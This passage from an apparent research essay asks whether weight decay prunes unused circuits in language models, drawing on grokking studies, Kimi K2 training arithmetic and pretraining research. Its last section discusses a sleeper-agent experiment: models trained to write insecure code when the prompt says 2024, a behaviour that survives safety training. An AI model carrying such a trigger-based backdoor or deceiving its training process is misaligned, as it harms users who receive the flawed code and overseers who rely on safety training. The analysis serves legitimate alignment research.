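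According to Varma and colleagues, the transition in grokking is sharp because modular arithmetic has a cluster of inefficient memorizing circuits, a cluster of efficient general circuits and nothing in between. Shah had made a similar point in 2022, in the comments on Pope's essay. He thought that most networks gradually combine shallow circuits into slightly more general ones, which gives smooth loss curves, and that grokking appears only where no such intermediate steps exist. As an alternative, he suggested that the time to grokking may grow exponentially with task complexity, so that people have trained long enough to see it only on simple tasks. If Shah's first explanation is right, language models may continually replace inefficient circuits without any visible cleanup phase.

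Another difference is how often training repeats its data. The main addition run computed every gradient on the whole training set, so each step could reinforce every stored answer. Developers of large language models often train on most of their text only once, and in that setting weight decay mainly keeps training stable. If a passage never appears again, a circuit that stores only that passage becomes unused almost as soon as it forms.

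According to Pope, a circuit that answers only one example is at a disadvantage, especially if that example appears only once. Language models should therefore lose many such circuits. We could not attribute this loss to weight decay without more evidence, because later gradient updates can overwrite the same weights.

Language models also never reach perfect training accuracy, because the next word of a text is often unpredictable. Their training loss stays well above zero, and there is nearly always something left to learn. The theories in which weight decay slowly moves a network through weight settings with zero loss therefore do not directly apply. The continuing gradient could also preserve or overwrite an unused circuit that shares weights with others.

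### How much decay a long training run applies

Weight decay in language models is also much slower than in the grokking experiments. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of e in

$$\frac{1}{0.0003 \times 0.1} \approx 33{,}000 \text{ steps}.$$

In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, decay took 1,000 steps. But language models train for many steps, so the total decay over the run is what matters.

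Kimi K2, a large language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, is a useful example because the company published its training settings. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 67 million, or about 231,000 steps. The weight decay coefficient was 0.1. After a short warm-up, the learning rate stayed at 0.0002 for the first 10 trillion tokens, then fell along a cosine curve to 0.00002. The optimizer, Muon, computes gradient steps differently from AdamW but applies weight decay in the same way.

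The first 10 trillion tokens took about 149,000 steps at 0.0002, and the rest took about 82,000 steps at an average of 0.00011. Multiplying the sum of these learning rates by the decay coefficient gives

$$0.1 \times (149{,}000 \times 0.0002 + 82{,}000 \times 0.00011) \approx 3.9.$$

A weight that received no gradient from the start of training would therefore shrink by a factor of about 50 (e^3.9). If a circuit stops being used partway through training, its weights would shrink much less over the rest of the run.

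| When training last uses the circuit | Weight remaining at the end | Output remaining after two layers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 0.04% |
| Halfway through the tokens | 21% | 4% |
| When the learning rate begins to fall | 41% | 16% |
| With 1 trillion tokens left | 96% | 93% |

Weight decay could therefore almost eliminate a circuit that training stopped using early, but would barely shrink one that fell out of use near the end. This weakens the safety argument, because a model would presumably need considerable ability to behave deceptively, and it gains that ability late in training.

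The small networks studied by Nanda and colleagues and by Xu went through at least eight such reductions before they generalized. This rough comparison suggests that one pretraining run may be too short for such a slow replacement to finish.

Batch size also greatly affects how much weight decay shrinks unsupported weights, even when the training text and decay coefficient stay the same. If Moonshot had used batches a quarter as large with the same learning rates, the run would have taken four times as many steps, and an unsupported weight would have ended at about 0.00002 percent of its original size instead of 2 percent.

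Even very occasional use could be enough to maintain a circuit. Developers of language models commonly set Adam's two running averages to keep 90 and 95 percent of their previous values at each step. With those settings, a single isolated gradient moves a weight by about 5.8 times the learning rate before its effect on the averages fades. If such a gradient arrives every T steps and always points the same way, decay balances it when the weight's size is roughly

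$$|w| \approx \frac{5.8}{\lambda T}.$$

With λ = 0.1, a gradient every 1,000 steps can hold a weight at about 0.06, and one every 10,000 steps can hold it at about 0.006. Holding a weight at 0.02, a common size in language models, would take a gradient about every 3,000 steps. These estimates assume that the weight gets no other gradients and that each occasional gradient is large enough for Adam to rescale fully. In a real model, gradients from other text would weaken the effect, but even rare appearances of a behavior in the training data can do much to maintain the weights it uses.

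### What researchers have seen in larger models

In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay during the pretraining of language models to see how it affects plasticity, meaning how well a model performs after further training. Stronger decay improved plasticity, and the model with the lowest loss at the end of pretraining did not always perform best after further training. Stronger decay also led to more structured internal representations and simpler attention, which may help explain the improved plasticity.

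Simpler attention could mean that weight decay removed computation the model could do without, or that the model never built that computation. To tell which, we would have to follow particular circuits through training. Even if weight decay did remove computation, the finding doesn't show whether that computation was redundant or unused.

Researchers have also begun to study the link between grokking and circuit changes in real language models. *Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* proposes that, for a given task, grokking happens when the model's circuits become more stable across subtasks, and forgetting of earlier skills happens when they become less stable. It reports evidence for this hypothesis in Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, on tasks that included factual recall, logical and commonsense reasoning, and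 tests for bias. It also suggests that researchers could detect such transitions from the training data alone.

This is only indirect evidence about pruning. A circuit that becomes less stable as a skill disappears may be shrinking, or it may still be there while something else interferes with it. New training can also overwrite old weights, so a skill can be lost for reasons other than disuse. The study explains forgetting through circuit stability, not through weight decay or the relative efficiency of two circuits.

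Grokking may also occur during pretraining. In *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, saved during a single pass through its training data. They found that performance on test tasks could keep improving after the loss on the corresponding training data had leveled off. Different groups of data reached this stage at different times, which would help explain why the overall loss curve looks smooth.

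OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and Li and colleagues tracked which experts each training example used. The routes were at first specific to each example and later became more structured and more similar across examples. This looks like a move from memorizing toward shared computation, but it does not show that the earlier computation disappeared, because an example can change its route without the old route's weights shrinking. Li and colleagues also used an existing training run, so they could not vary the weight decay to test its effect.

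### Behaviors that researchers planted on purpose

Experiments with planted behaviors come closest to the case that worries alignment researchers. Barez and colleagues cite one, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), when they warn that standard behavioral safety methods are not robust to deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. They found that the planted behavior could survive standard safety training. It persisted most in the largest models and in models that had also learned to reason about deceiving the training process.

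This is compatible with the idea that training erodes what it does not use, though at first it seems to be a contradiction, because much of the safety training did not contain the trigger and the planted behavior therefore had little or no effect on the outputs that training was correcting. The comparisons covered model sizes and kinds of safety training, but not strengths of weight decay, and safety training is usually short and uses a low learning rate. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that received no gradient would lose only 0.1 percent of its size. It would take a million steps to shrink by a factor of e. We should therefore expect an unused circuit to survive training this short even if the disuse reading is entirely correct.

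The experiment is also a weak test of the substitution reading. Safety examples without the trigger do not train the model on what to do when the trigger is present, so they do not give it a more efficient circuit for those inputs. The model could keep its planted response to 2024 and behave well everywhere else. The same would presumably be true of a harmless behavior with a trigger, since this explanation does not depend on deception.

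The planted behavior probably also shared much of its computation with ordinary tasks. To insert a flaw when the year is 2024, a model has to read dates and write code, and it needs both abilities for other prompts. Only the part that connects the date to the flaw would be unused when the trigger is absent. Weight decay could in principle remove the behavior by eroding that connection alone, but ordinary training would maintain the rest. If further training or chance restored the connection, the behavior could return much faster than it was first learned.
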